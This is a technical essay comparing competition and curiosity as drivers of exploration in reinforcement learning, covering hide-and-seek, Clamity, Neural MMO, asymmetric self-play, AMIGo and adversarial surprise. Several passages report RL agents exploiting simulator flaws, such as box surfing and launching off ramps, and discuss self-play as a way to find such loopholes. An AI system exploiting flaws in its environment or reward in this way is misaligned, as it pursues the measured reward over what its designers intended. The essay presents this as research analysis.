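Box surfing counts as an environment exploit because nobody intended seekers to drive boxes around, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it. "Bug" may be slightly too strong, since the simulator worked as designed, but the design let agents move in a way that real bodies can't. Baker and colleagues take much the same view in their paper, where they group box surfing with running away behind boxes and other uses of inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

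Of the six stages, the fifth exploits a loophole in the simulator, and the sixth, in which hiders lock the boxes in advance, is a response to that exploit. The first four did not surprise the team, according to Quanta Magazine. If the simulator had let agents push themselves only while standing on the ground, they might have stopped at four stages or found something else. The two unexpected stages are therefore good evidence that competition can find loopholes, but weaker evidence that it leads to skills that would work in the real world.

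Whether trapping the seekers counts as an exploit is less clear than the table suggests. If the hiders trapped them during a preparation phase, they arguably gained from an unintended side effect of the rule that keeps seekers still. But the objects are meant for blocking an opponent's path. The classification depends on what the designers intended, which is a weakness of any count of exploits made in hindsight.

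None of the reported behaviours looks like a pure opponent exploit, though box surfing comes close because it wins only while hiders leave at least one usable box unlocked. Surfing would mostly stop working against hiders from the sixth stage, but the flaw in the movement rule would remain, so that result wouldn't show that the seekers had merely taken advantage of careless opponents. A researcher could test for the flaw directly by placing a seeker on an unlocked box with no hiders present and seeing whether the box moves.

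### How long it took

Baker and colleagues report that box surfing appeared after about 380 million games, or roughly 91 billion steps at 240 steps a game. With two to six agents in each game, that is roughly 180 to 550 billion agent steps. Quanta Magazine says box surfing appeared after almost 390 million games. Baker told Benson that the games took five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

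The gap before box surfing is more informative than the total. Ramp defence had appeared by about 110 million games according to Quanta Magazine, or 132.3 million according to Baker and colleagues' training figures. About 250 million more games, or about 60 billion steps, then passed without a new stage. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers suspected the agents had finished developing new strategies. If the researchers had stopped at twice the number of games needed to reach ramp defence, they would have missed box surfing.

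This matters for the comparison with curiosity because the researchers ended the curiosity runs once the movement of agents and boxes had levelled off. That rule is reasonable for an experiment about movement but poor for finding rare loopholes, and a similar rule might well have ended the hide-and-seek run during the long gap. To count loopholes fairly, researchers would have to train both kinds of agent for the same number of steps, even when nothing seems to be happening.

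### Why the walls mattered

The sequence depended on variation in the environment as well as on competition. Baker and colleagues tested this by changing how much the environment varied from game to game. The agents went through all six stages when walls were randomly generated, but as few as two in versions without random walls. Because each stage responds to the one before, those two were presumably chasing and then building shelters, with no use of ramps and no box surfing.

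The agents in the simpler versions still had opponents that learned and adapted, but they lacked variety in the situations they met. One plausible reason variety matters is that a lucky first success may depend on the layout. Suppose a seeker will happen to use a ramp to get over a wall only where the walls form a certain corner, and one random layout in 200 has such a corner. Over 100 million games with random layouts, seekers will meet that corner about 500,000 times, whereas with a fixed layout they will meet it in every game or in none.

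The hiders may benefit from variety too. In a single layout, they can learn one fixed routine, such as pushing a particular box into a particular doorway, but random walls require a more general way of building shelters, which would give the seekers a wider range of defences to work against. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations. It also counts stages rather than loopholes, so it doesn't show whether agents in the simpler worlds still pushed ramps through walls or launched themselves off ramps.

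This result means that box surfing was due partly to the random environment, not only to competition. A proper test would train competitive agents and curious agents, each with and without random walls, and count the loopholes found in all four cases. Baker and colleagues report how many stages competition reached in varied and in simpler worlds, but give no matching figures for curiosity. In the movement comparison, the curious agents also had a smaller starting area, which reduced the variety of situations they could encounter.

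### Could curious agents have found the same loopholes?

The curious agents could exert the same forces and grip the same kinds of object as the hide-and-seek agents, but their surroundings often prevented them from using the loopholes. Baker and colleagues removed the ramps from the curious agents' training worlds for four of the five transfer tests. The exception was presumably the sequential lock test, which needs ramps. Without a ramp, an agent can use only one of the four loopholes, running away with a box. It cannot get onto a box, push a ramp through a wall or launch itself from a ramp.

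It is less clear whether ramps were available in the movement comparison, because its curves cover only boxes and agents. The curves would be a poor guide to loopholes either way, because a box moving across the floor adds the same amount to the total whether an agent is pushing it or riding on it.

Tech Monitor's article appears to mix up two parts of OpenAI's post. It quotes OpenAI's description of count-based exploration and then lists the removal of ramps and the launches into the air as outcomes, so a reader could think the curious agents produced them. But the captions attribute these behaviours to hiders and seekers, and the article itself mentions opponents. The curious agents had no hiding or seeking to do.

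Even with ramps present, the loopholes an agent found would have depended heavily on what it counted. An agent that counts only box positions earns the same reward for surfing a box to a place as for pushing it there along the floor, and surfing takes far more preparation. It earns nothing for pushing a ramp through a wall, because it doesn't count ramp positions. Running away with a box, however, is close to ideal for this agent, provided that the program still distinguishes between positions outside the play area and that no penalty applies there.

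With the full observation, standing on a box or seeing a ramp outside the walls would probably count as new, but so would almost everything else, as the earlier arithmetic on cells suggests. The agent would have little incentive to seek out those situations in particular. Random network distillation (RND) might have done better, because the view from the top of a box is probably less familiar than another view from the floor. An RND agent in a world with ramps therefore seems the most likely to find box surfing without an opponent. It would still have to get onto the box first, which takes several steps that the bonus doesn't reward in themselves.

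### Reaching a loophole, keeping it and having someone notice

People can report a loophole only if agents reach it and keep using it, and someone then sees the behaviour in a recording or finds a trace of it in the statistics. Reports of surprising behaviour therefore reflect all three steps and leave out any loopholes that people missed.

The main difference between competition and curiosity is how long they keep rewarding a behaviour after it first occurs. If surfing a box exposes the hiders 50 steps sooner, each seeker earns +1 instead of −1 on those steps, a gain of 100 points in that game. Surfing is worth the same in every later game until the hiders learn to counter it. A count-based curiosity bonus, by contrast, shrinks to a hundredth of its first value by the ten-thousandth visit, and by then the agent has reason to go elsewhere.

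Researchers can miss a loophole that an agent finds but rarely uses. If competing seekers surfed in 30% of games, researchers who watched 100 recorded games would almost certainly see it. If a curious agent surfed once in every 100,000 episodes, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it in 100 recordings. Over 100 million episodes, that agent would have surfed about 1,000 times, yet researchers relying on the recordings would very likely report that it never did.

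Competing agents don't keep every strategy they find, either. Quanta Magazine reports that hiders learned to defend against surfing after 458 million games, so seekers had roughly 70 to 80 million games in which to surf unopposed. Once hiders lock the boxes, seekers have much less reason to surf, and someone who looked only at the final agents might not see any surfing. They would still see hiders locking every box, which is a clue to the earlier behaviour, whereas a novelty bonus leaves no comparable clue after it fades.

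OpenAI points out that reward in a multi-agent game may not show whether both sides are improving or both have stagnated. If the seekers found a loophole and the hiders quickly countered it, the average score could stay about the same. To notice the loophole, researchers have to watch games or track statistics chosen in advance, such as how far a ramp moves. The clips therefore depend on what the team noticed as well as what the agents did.

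This explanation of why competitive agents' loopholes are easier to see fits what Baker and colleagues reported, but it rests on reasoning rather than measurement. We found no search of the curious agents' training history for these behaviours, and the frequencies in the example above are invented. The curious agents may never have reached any of the loopholes, or may have reached several that nobody recorded.

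Testing it would require few new tools. The simulator already knows where every object is, so a program could flag each time a ramp ends up outside the walls, an agent rises higher than the top of a box, or a box slides while the only agent touching it is standing on top. Researchers could then compare when each event first happened and how often it happened later, for competing and curious agents trained for the same number of steps. If the curious agents found as many loopholes but repeated them less, competition's advantage would be that it makes loopholes easier to notice. That would still help someone looking for flaws in an environment, although logging the curious agents' behavior would already have given them the same list without an opponent.

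## Crowded and solitary agents in the Clamity game

Clamity, a grid game about clams, allows a more direct comparison of competition and curiosity than hide-and-seek does. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) trained some agents in crowds and others alone, then scored all of them playing alone. The agents trained in crowds learned the best way to play, while those trained alone did not, even with a curiosity bonus. This is good evidence that competition can get a learner to abandon a poor strategy it has settled on, but in this game crowding pushes agents toward the better strategy.

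### Why a lone agent settles too soon

In Clamity, each agent starts as a free-swimming larva near the centre of a map of 36 by 60 cells. It sees a window of 15 by 15 cells centred on itself, about a tenth of the map. At any point it can settle, which turns it into an adult clam that can't move for the rest of the 250-step episode. A shell then grows around it, up to a maximum size, and the clam earns reward by filtering food at a rate proportional to the size of its shell. It earns extra reward if its shell covers any part of a nutrient patch more than ten steps from the start.

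The best plan for a lone agent is to swim straight to a patch and settle there, but learning pulls it the other way. Ignoring the time the shell takes to grow, an agent that settles in open water at step t earns about

(250 − t) × r

where r is the reward per step. With r = 1, settling at step 50 earns 200, settling at step 10 earns 240 and settling at step 1 earns 249. Whenever the agent happens to settle a little earlier, it scores a little more, and training strengthens the habit until it settles on its first move.

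The trip to a patch takes few steps by comparison. A clam that settled on a patch at step 16 would still have 234 steps left, so the patch would only have to raise its reward by about 6% to make up for the swim. But the agent never gets there to find out. If it picks at random among seven actions (four moves, two turns and settling), it will still be swimming after 11 steps in about 18% of episodes, and after 50 steps in about one in 2,200. It also has to keep heading roughly the same way across open water, where nothing in its view changes. A patch 11 cells away in a straight line comes into view only after four moves.

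Leibo and colleagues describe Clamity as a multi-agent counterpart to *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the two games are hard for different reasons. Rewards are so rare in *Montezuma's Revenge* that even a small novelty bonus can guide the agent. In Clamity, the agent is rewarded immediately for not exploring, so a novelty bonus has to outweigh that reward.

### What a crowd changes

Clams whose shells touch become unhealthy and filter no food, so a group that starts in the middle of the map and settles immediately earns little or nothing. If the water is open, 221 cells lie within ten steps of the centre. Thirty-two clams would have about seven cells each in that area, which is less than a 3-by-3 square. If they spread over the whole map, they would have about 68 each.

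The crowd also changes how the reward rises on the way to a patch. A lone agent loses a little reward with each of its first few moves towards one. An agent in a crowd may gain from moving just a few cells, because its shell then has room to grow. As others do the same, it has to go further to find space, and eventually some agents reach the patches. The long unrewarded trip becomes a series of small improvements, each of which an agent can learn through ordinary reinforcement learning.

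Leibo and colleagues added a rule that links the size of the crowd to its success. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes in preindustrial societies led to population growth. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, a species is a group of agents that share one neural network, and an island is a separate copy of the game. Before each episode, the program assigns each of a species' 960 individuals to an island at random, with probabilities

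P(island i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

where w is a weight that the program keeps for each island. After the episode, it works out the average reward that the species earned on each island and shifts the weights towards the islands where it did well. A second term in the update favours an even spread, so that some individuals remain on the less successful islands.

With 60 islands, the number Leibo and colleagues used in another game, equal weights would put an average of 16 individuals on each. Raising one island's weight by 0.69 doubles its term in the formula, so its expected population rises to about 31, while that of every other island drops slightly below 16. The total stays at 960, which keeps the amount of computation fixed.

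The rule is meant to stop agents from settling for a solution that already works. A strategy that works with few neighbours attracts more of them, and may then stop working. In this form of exploration by exploitation, the pressure to change comes from growing numbers rather than a cleverer opponent.

It is less clear how much island populations grew in Clamity. Because the total number of individuals is fixed, a population can grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. Neighbours in this game also only hinder each other, so individuals would probably end up fairly evenly spread. Leibo and colleagues report that the best islands in most runs settled at around 32 individuals, but they don't give the number of islands for Clamity. With 30 islands, an even spread would already put 32 on each.

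### Training in company and testing alone

A crowd of 32 might find the patches because 32 agents search more of the map than one. To rule this out, Leibo and colleagues gave each species an extra island where a single individual played alone, and reported scores only from there. That individual's experience also trained the shared network, but it made up only about 1/961 of the training experience. A good score on the solitary island therefore shows that the network learned behavior from crowded play that is also useful to an agent playing alone.

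The experiment compared four ways of training. In the first, a single agent played only on solitary islands, with 32 copies running in parallel. In the second, a single agent also received a bonus from the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next observation. In the other two, agents trained in crowds, one with the Malthusian rule and one with a fixed population of 32.

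| Training | Result when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Plain single agent | Never got beyond settling at once |
| Single agent with ICM | Found patches occasionally, mostly early in training |
| Fixed population of 32 | Found the best solution less consistently, and later fell back to settling at once |
| Malthusian population | Kept using the best solution once it had found it |

The ICM agent visited the patches so rarely that the visits did not show up in its reward curve after smoothing over 100 points. The visits still distinguish it from the plain agent, but they were too infrequent for it to learn from them. The agents trained in crowds found the patches and learned to return regularly.

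The test favours the single agents in one respect, because Leibo and colleagues scored them in the same conditions they had trained in. The Malthusian agents had trained in a crowd but were scored without the neighbours that had shaped their behaviour. They could easily have learned to swim away from other clams and to settle immediately when they saw none. They still swam to the patches, which makes the result more convincing.

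The difference between the fixed and Malthusian populations is harder to interpret. Leibo and colleagues say only that the fixed population was "apparently" less consistent and more prone to forgetting, and they don't give the number of runs. They also chose its size of 32 after seeing where the Malthusian populations had settled, so the fixed population benefited from information from the Malthusian runs.

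The fixed population differed in other ways too. It lived on one island, so its solitary individual supplied about 1/33 of the experience, roughly 30 times the share in the Malthusian case. Before the network has learned to use the patches, that solitary experience rewards settling at once whenever no other clam is in view. Malthusian populations also varied in size from episode to episode, which may have taught the network to play with few neighbours as well as many. Either difference, rather than population growth, might explain the relapse. A fixed population of 960 spread over 30 islands would have been a better control, and Leibo and colleagues used that arrangement in their other game.

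### How closely the training matched

The comparison controls for the amount of experience better than the 960 agents on one side might suggest. The curves plot reward against the number of network updates, and every update used a batch of 32 recorded stretches of play. At any point on the curves, the single-agent and crowd-trained networks had therefore learned from the same number of recordings, so the crowd's advantage cannot come simply from more data per update.

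The crowds may still have generated more play than the network used. Each island sent its recordings to a circular queue, which typically discards old entries when new ones arrive too quickly. The extra play would make the Malthusian method need more computation, but it wouldn't by itself give the network more to learn from.

The recordings also differ in content. A clam that settles on its first move has no real decisions left for the other 249 steps, so most of a solitary learner's batches soon consist of motionless clams. The solitary learner therefore sees far fewer examples of swimming for the same number of updates. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because it results from the trap that the experiment was meant to study.

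Leibo and colleagues fixed the shared training settings before running either the Malthusian agents or the plain single agent and did not change them afterwards. The hide-and-seek comparison lacked this important safeguard. The safeguard did not cover every setting, however. The rate at which populations adapted was 1,000 times higher in Clamity than in one version of the other game, so the researchers presumably chose it to suit each game. The paper does not give the weight of the ICM bonus, a setting that matters just as much to the curious agent.

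### How much the result says about curiosity

The missing weight is a serious gap because reward and curiosity directly conflict in Clamity. If r is 1, the agent loses 1 point for each extra step it swims, and a bonus of 0.1 per step will not keep it moving. A bonus of 5 might keep it swimming long after it has found a patch. When Kayal and colleagues compared intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds, they used the best weights from earlier work or searched for good values themselves. A similar search in Clamity would show whether the ICM agent failed at all weights or only at the one it had.

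ICM also works especially poorly in open water. When the view stays the same from one step to the next, the next observation is easy to predict, and the bonus soon falls to almost nothing. A count bonus on the agent's position would keep rewarding it for reaching new cells, even when they look identical, and might well have led a lone agent to the patches. But someone would have to decide to count positions, since counting images would run into the same problem as ICM.

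Leibo and colleagues tested whether one curiosity bonus could overcome a tempting reward, a narrower question than how widely a curious agent explores. They did not train an agent on curiosity alone. With no reward for filtering food, such an agent would have little reason to settle, because a motionless clam sees very little that is new. It might have swum across much of the map and passed several patches.

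They measured reward, which doesn't settle the question of state coverage either. An agent that toured the map for 200 steps before settling in open water would cover far more of it than one that settled at once, but would earn only about 50 points at r = 1, compared with 249. The patches are also an intended part of the game, and reaching one is a single skill. Clamity therefore provides no evidence about whether competition leads agents to find more loopholes, and very little about whether it leads them to develop more varied skills.

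In their position paper on autocurricula, Leibo and colleagues say more broadly that the Malthusian method escapes poor solutions where state-of-the-art single-agent methods cannot avoid getting stuck. Results from one game and one curiosity method are not enough to support that claim. The game's design also favoured the Malthusian method, because the researchers made crowding harmful and placed the best spots away from the crowd. If the best spot had been near the centre, or at the end of a passage wide enough for only one agent, pressure to spread out might not have made it easier to find.

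### Crowding measured by map coverage

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, measured map coverage, which Clamity leaves out. Their agents live in a grid world with limited food, unlimited water and, in some versions, combat. Each agent earns 1 point for every step it survives. On a fixed map, coverage increased with the number of agents allowed at once, and Suarez and colleagues attribute this to agents spreading out to avoid competition. Separately trained populations tended to occupy different regions. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) presents the same findings from an earlier version of the environment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

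The effect was much less clear when the map changed between games. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored it well, which suggests that varied surroundings can produce much of the exploration that competition does. The result on the fixed map is also hard to interpret, because 128 agents will probably visit more cells in total than 16 even if no individual travels further. Suarez and colleagues had no solitary test like the one in Clamity to separate greater numbers from longer individual journeys, and no curiosity-trained agents. They conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", which seems to describe Clamity too, where crowding made the patches easier to find because the game already rewarded moving outwards.

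### Specialists in the second game

The other game in the Malthusian paper, Allelopathy, is more relevant to skill diversity. Agents eat two types of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth. An agent earns more for each successive shrub of the same type, but its reward drops back to 1 when it switches. Specialists therefore do better than agents that eat whatever is nearby, and each kind of specialist helps the other by clearing competing shrubs.

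Leibo and colleagues compared one species of 960 individuals with four species of 240, each species with its own network. The four species earned more, both in total and per individual. A single network has to learn both specialisms and how to choose between them, whereas separate networks can each learn one. This is reasonable evidence that several networks can divide up the work more easily than one. But we can learn little from it about how competition compares with curiosity, because all the methods were multi-agent and none used a novelty bonus.

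### A second comparison that had no competitors

Baker and colleagues cite the Malthusian paper and *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) as having made comparisons similar to theirs. The second paper has no competing agents. A single agent moves around a simulated room with one or two objects. One of its networks learns to predict the effects of its actions, another learns to predict the first network's errors, and the agent favours actions that should produce large errors. Haber and colleagues call this adversarial, but both networks belong to the same agent. They compared curious agents with versions that acted at random or had part of their network frozen, and left other animate agents to future work. Their best curious agent had an object in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for the matching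 random agent and 12.8% for a version that made its predictions in a learned encoding, as ICM does.

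## One agent setting tasks for another, compared with novelty bonuses

Hide-and-seek players compete over who can see whom, and clams compete for space, so any exploring they do is a by-product. Other researchers make exploration the purpose of the contest by rewarding one learner for finding situations that a second learner cannot handle. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version of this method and tested it against novelty bonuses. The method is itself a kind of intrinsic motivation, since the agent generates the rewards for both learners. Tests of it show how well a rival works when researchers design it to cause exploration, but they are much weaker evidence about contests in which exploration is only a side effect.

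### How Alice and Bob train each other

In asymmetric self-play, two policies called Alice and Bob take turns controlling one body, such as a simulated worm or a figure in a maze. Alice goes first and changes the world by moving around or flipping switches, then chooses to stop. In the reverse version, Bob has to put everything back as it was before Alice's turn, so the environment must allow actions to be undone. The repeat version is for environments that can be reset. The program resets the world after Alice's turn, and Bob has to reach the state that she reached. Bob also trains without Alice on a target task, which is the one the researchers care about.

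The two rewards in a self-play episode are

R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, t_B is the number Bob takes, and γ scales both rewards to suit the target task. Bob does better by finishing sooner, and Alice does better when Bob is slow. If Bob runs out of time, the program sets t_B to t_max − t_A, where t_max is the limit for the whole episode. Alice's reward for a task that Bob fails is therefore γ(t_max − 2t_A), or zero if that is negative.

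The table uses the values from one of the maze experiments, t_max = 80 and γ = 0.1, with invented tasks.

| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the light, which Bob can already copy | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Turn off the light and close the door, which Bob fails | 12 | 68 | 5.6 | −6.8 |
| Do both and cross the maze, which Bob fails | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

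Bob fails both of the longer tasks, but Alice earns almost three times as much for the shorter of the two, because each extra step lowers her reward by 0.2. Training therefore pushes Alice towards the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Once Bob can do it in 12 steps, Alice's reward for it falls to zero and a slightly harder task becomes the best choice.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw roughly this sequence in a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. Alice began by touching nothing, then set tasks that involved one object, then two and three. A random policy in Alice's place never used more than one object in an episode.

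The same formula would reward Alice for exploiting a simulator glitch. If Alice could push a box through a wall in three steps and Bob could not copy this in the time left, Alice would earn a reward of 7.4. Alice would keep earning it until Bob learned the trick, and by then both policies could perform it. This makes asymmetric self-play a plausible way to search for loopholes, but the published tests measure performance on target tasks, not the number of loopholes found.

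The method also comes with a theoretical claim. Suppose that neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed. Then Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The argument has two parts:

1. Alice must be earning nothing. If Alice earned a reward on some task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice did, and could improve by using the fastest route.
2. Bob cannot be slow on a task that Alice never sets. If Bob were, Alice could start setting it, take the fastest route and earn a reward, which the first part rules out.

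This holds if the world has a finite number of states, each action always has the same effect in a given state, and the policies are tables with a separate entry for every pair of current and target states. The world must also be resettable or perfectly reversible, and the starting states must cover the whole state space. The last condition removes much of the exploration problem, because agents that can start anywhere don't have to find distant states themselves.

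Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is much weaker in practice. When training changes the policies only a little at a time, Bob is guaranteed to be fast only on tasks that Alice has some probability of setting. With neural networks, there is no guarantee. Alice is rewarded for finding the single hardest task for Bob, and has no incentive to set a wide range of tasks. In their swimming experiment, Alice tended to stop in the same direction from her starting point, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. The researchers suggest training several Alices and keeping their policies different.

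### Tests against exploration bonuses

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared self-play with an exploration bonus in four environments, using ten runs for each of their own results. The simplest environment was a hallway of 25 states, where Bob had to walk from a random start to a random target and stop there. The bonus here was count-based, and they chose the weight that gave the most successes after 200,000 episodes. With self-play, Bob learned easy trips first and then longer ones, and ended up doing as well as an agent with the bonus. Both learned much faster than an agent with no exploration method.

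A random Alice helped at first but then held Bob back. A random walk of 30 steps typically ends only five or six states from its start, while the ends of the hallway are 24 steps apart, so Bob got little practice at long trips. Alice's adaptation to Bob evidently matters, since moving at random did not work as well.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to escape, and earns a reward only when it does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues took their baselines for this task from published curves for Tang and colleagues' SimHash method, which counts compressed states, and VIME, which rewards an agent for gaining information about how its environment works. Self-play performed about as well as both.

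SwimmerGather uses the MuJoCo physics simulator. A worm with two joints swims through a thick fluid, earning 1 point for each green apple it eats and losing 1 for each red bomb it touches. There were no apples or bombs during self-play, so Bob could learn from Alice how to swim but not what to swim towards. The agent trained with self-play started earning rewards significantly earlier than SimHash or VIME, but levelled off at about the same score as SimHash.

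The published baselines differed from the self-play agent in at least one way that could affect exploration. The self-play worm held each action for 150 frames, compared with 50 in the SimHash and VIME experiments, although episodes lasted equally long. Holding actions for longer can make random movement go further. If the worm moved in a simple random walk, taking a third as many steps, each three times as long, would carry it about 1.7 times as far. Swimming is more complicated than that, but the difference could account for some of the early lead.

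Self-play's clearest win was in StarCraft. The agent controlled workers and buildings at the start of a game with no enemies. After 200 steps, it earned 1 point for each Marine, a basic soldier, that it had built. To build one, it had to mine minerals, construct a barracks and then train the soldier there. The count-based agent's bonus used counts of combinations of minerals, workers, buildings and Marines, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues tuned the weight of that bonus. The self-play agent still learned faster and finished with a higher score, and it stayed ahead when they extended the episode to 300 steps.

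Both StarCraft methods used the same summary of the game, so the summary did not put the count-based agent at a disadvantage. But in self-play, Bob succeeded if he had at least as many of every item in the summary as Alice, which gave him practice at building up an economy. A count bonus rewards any unfamiliar combination of items, including one with few minerals and no soldiers. Self-play may therefore have done better partly because its success rule was already close to the target task.

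The maze results show how much this similarity matters. In the target task, the light was always off at the start. When it was off at the start of only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well but the repeat version did poorly. In the reverse version, Alice often turned the light off and Bob learned to turn it back on, as the target task required. In the repeat version, Bob more often had to copy Alice in turning it off. The rivalry was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how well Bob's practice matched the test.

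### The self-play steps left off the axis

In experiments other than the hallway task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted performance against the amount of training on the target task, leaving out self-play. They treated self-play as "free" because it uses no reward from the environment, much as researchers who train on both labelled and unlabelled data often count only the labelled examples. This makes sense if rewards are the hardest part to obtain, for example when a person has to score each attempt. In a simulator, the program calculates rewards automatically, and the main burden is running the simulation.

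The choice also leaves out the steps that matter most in a comparison of exploration methods, because much of the exploration happens in self-play episodes, which the axis omits. An agent with a novelty bonus explores during the target task, so the axis includes all of its exploration steps.

How much this matters depends on the share of training spent on self-play. If the share is s, total training is 1/(1 − s) times the amount plotted. The share was 1% for Mountain Car and 10% for StarCraft, which gives multipliers of about 1.01 and 1.11. For SwimmerGather, it was 10% with Reinforce, a basic method of improving a policy, and 75% with TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Total training with TRPO was therefore four times the amount plotted.

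Suppose a count-based agent needs 5 million target-task steps to reach some score, and an agent trained with self-play needs 2 million.

| Method (invented learning times) | Steps on the axis | Self-play steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | 5 million | 0 | 5 million |
| Self-play, 10% of training | 2 million | 0.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Self-play, 75% of training | 2 million | 6 million | 8 million |

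If self-play steps are left out, as on the published axes, self-play is two and a half times as fast in both cases. Counting all steps barely changes the result when self-play makes up 10% of them, but at 75% self-play becomes the slower method. The early lead on SwimmerGather could therefore disappear with TRPO, but would probably remain with Reinforce. The StarCraft result probably holds too, because self-play finished with a higher score as well as learning faster.

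In the hallway, the only one of the four tests where the axis covers all training examples, self-play matched counting rather than beating it. That fits the concern about uncounted steps, but the hallway has only 25 states, which also makes it very easy for a counting method.

### Two agents that learn the same task

*Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) used a rival that did not have to set tasks. Two agents, A and B, learn the same task separately, and the program then adjusts their rewards by comparing where they went. A loses 1 point for each state it visited that is close to one B recently visited, and B gains 1 point for each such match. The penalty pushes A away from places B reaches, and the bonus draws B to places A has found. After training, only A is tested.

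For example, suppose both agents normally receive −1 on every step until they reach the goal. If one of A's positions in a batch of recorded steps is close to two of B's, A's reward for that position drops to −2, because the penalty of 1 applies only once. B's reward for each of its two positions rises to 0. B gains 1 for each of A's positions that is close to its own, so a single position of B's that is close to five of A's would earn a reward of 4.

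Liu and colleagues compared their competitive method with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) on the four maze and robot tasks where they could get ICM to work. The competitive method did better, both when each method was used alone and when each was combined with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. The comparison controlled for the amount of experience better than most do. Single-agent methods used 30 parallel workers, while the competitive method used 15 for each of its two agents, so adding the second agent did not double the data.

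Maps of where the agents went in a U-shaped maze suggest that competition did not help by spreading them more widely. With competition, the agent concentrated its visits near the goal and got caught along the outer walls less often. Liu and colleagues think competition made exploration more relevant to the task, since both agents were learning that task, and they conclude that a lack of variety in the states visited was not the underlying problem. The maps come partly from agents already good at reaching the goal, which have less reason to wander. Even so, the competitive method performed better than curiosity while its agent's movement looked narrower.

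### A teacher that does not move

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) replaced Alice with a teacher that only names goals. Chen and colleagues later used this method as a baseline in the hide-and-seek world. The teacher picks a tile on a grid, and a student has to change what is on that tile by moving there, picking up an object or opening a door. Because the teacher takes no actions in the world, it adds no episodes that a plot's axis could leave out. It can also name places that the student has never reached, whereas Alice has to reach a place before setting it as a goal.

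The teacher earns 0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more, and loses 0.3 if the student gets there sooner or fails. If t* is 10, the teacher earns 0.7 for a goal that takes 15 steps and loses 0.3 for one that takes 4 or is impossible. The threshold t* rises by 1 whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row, taking more than t* steps each time. Unlike Alice, who earns most when Bob fails, this teacher earns a reward only if the student eventually succeeds.

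Campero and colleagues ran AMIGo and the baseline methods five times on each of six MiniGrid tasks, where the layout changes every episode. The reward is at most just under 1, and it falls the longer the agent takes.

| Task | AMIGo | RND | Counts | ICM | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 |
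| Obstructed maze, medium to hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo and random network distillation (RND) were about equal on the first three tasks, and AMIGo did better on the last three. AMIGo's score of 0.17 on the hardest maze comes from one successful run out of five, so it shows that AMIGo can solve the task but not that it does so reliably.

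Asymmetric self-play scored zero on every task in the comparison, including those that RND and counting handled well. Campero and colleagues used the original code and checked that the method could learn simpler grids. They tuned three of its settings, compared with eleven for AMIGo, and tried only the reverse version. More tuning might have helped, but the result makes it hard to argue that adversarial goal-setting beats novelty bonuses in general.

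The methods also differed in what the agent saw. With AMIGo, the agent saw the whole grid because its goals are coordinates, while the novelty bonuses worked best when the agent saw only the part of the grid around it. Campero and colleagues tried four combinations of full and partial views and reported the best for each method, which favored the baselines. On the medium key corridor, RND scored 0.89 with partial views and zero with full ones. The layout changes every episode, so almost every full view is new. Counting full observations probably ran into the same problem in hide-and-seek. If Campero and colleagues had given every method the full view, AMIGo would have seemed far better than RND on tasks where the two are about equal. This is also a reason to be cautious about the hide-and-seek comparison, where Baker and colleagues tried RND with only one kind of observation.

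AMIGo's lead on the harder tasks depends on two additions to the teacher's adversarial reward. The teacher also received the task's own reward whenever the student solved the task, and a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents changed between episodes, which steered it towards things like doors and keys. When Campero and colleagues removed either addition, AMIGo earned nothing on the four hardest tasks. The novelty methods had no equivalent of the bonus for changing tiles, which may explain much of the gap. Campero and colleagues left testing whether such a bonus would help those methods to later work.

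### Competing over surprise

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct test of state coverage. Two policies again take turns controlling one body within an episode. The Control policy is rewarded when its observations are predictable, and the Explore policy gets the opposite reward. Explore therefore has to leave the body somewhere that Control cannot quickly make its observations predictable again.

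Surprise is again the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, as estimated by a model trained during the episode. If Control ends its turn in a quiet room where the model gives the view a probability of 0.9, Explore earns about 0.1 per step. In a room with flashing lights where the probability is 0.001, Explore earns about 6.9. Only observations from the second half of Control's turn count, so Control has time to leave a surprising room.

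The method is meant to solve the noisy TV problem. Fickinger and colleagues show that an agent which maximises the variety of its observations spends time in each state in proportion to e^h, where h measures how random the view from that state is. If three rooms always look the same and a fourth shows one of 100 equally likely views, the agent will spend 100/103 of its time, or about 97%, in the fourth. They use this as a model of RND, though real RND only approximates it. In their game, Control leaves noisy rooms, so Explore gains nothing lasting from the noise and has to find new places.

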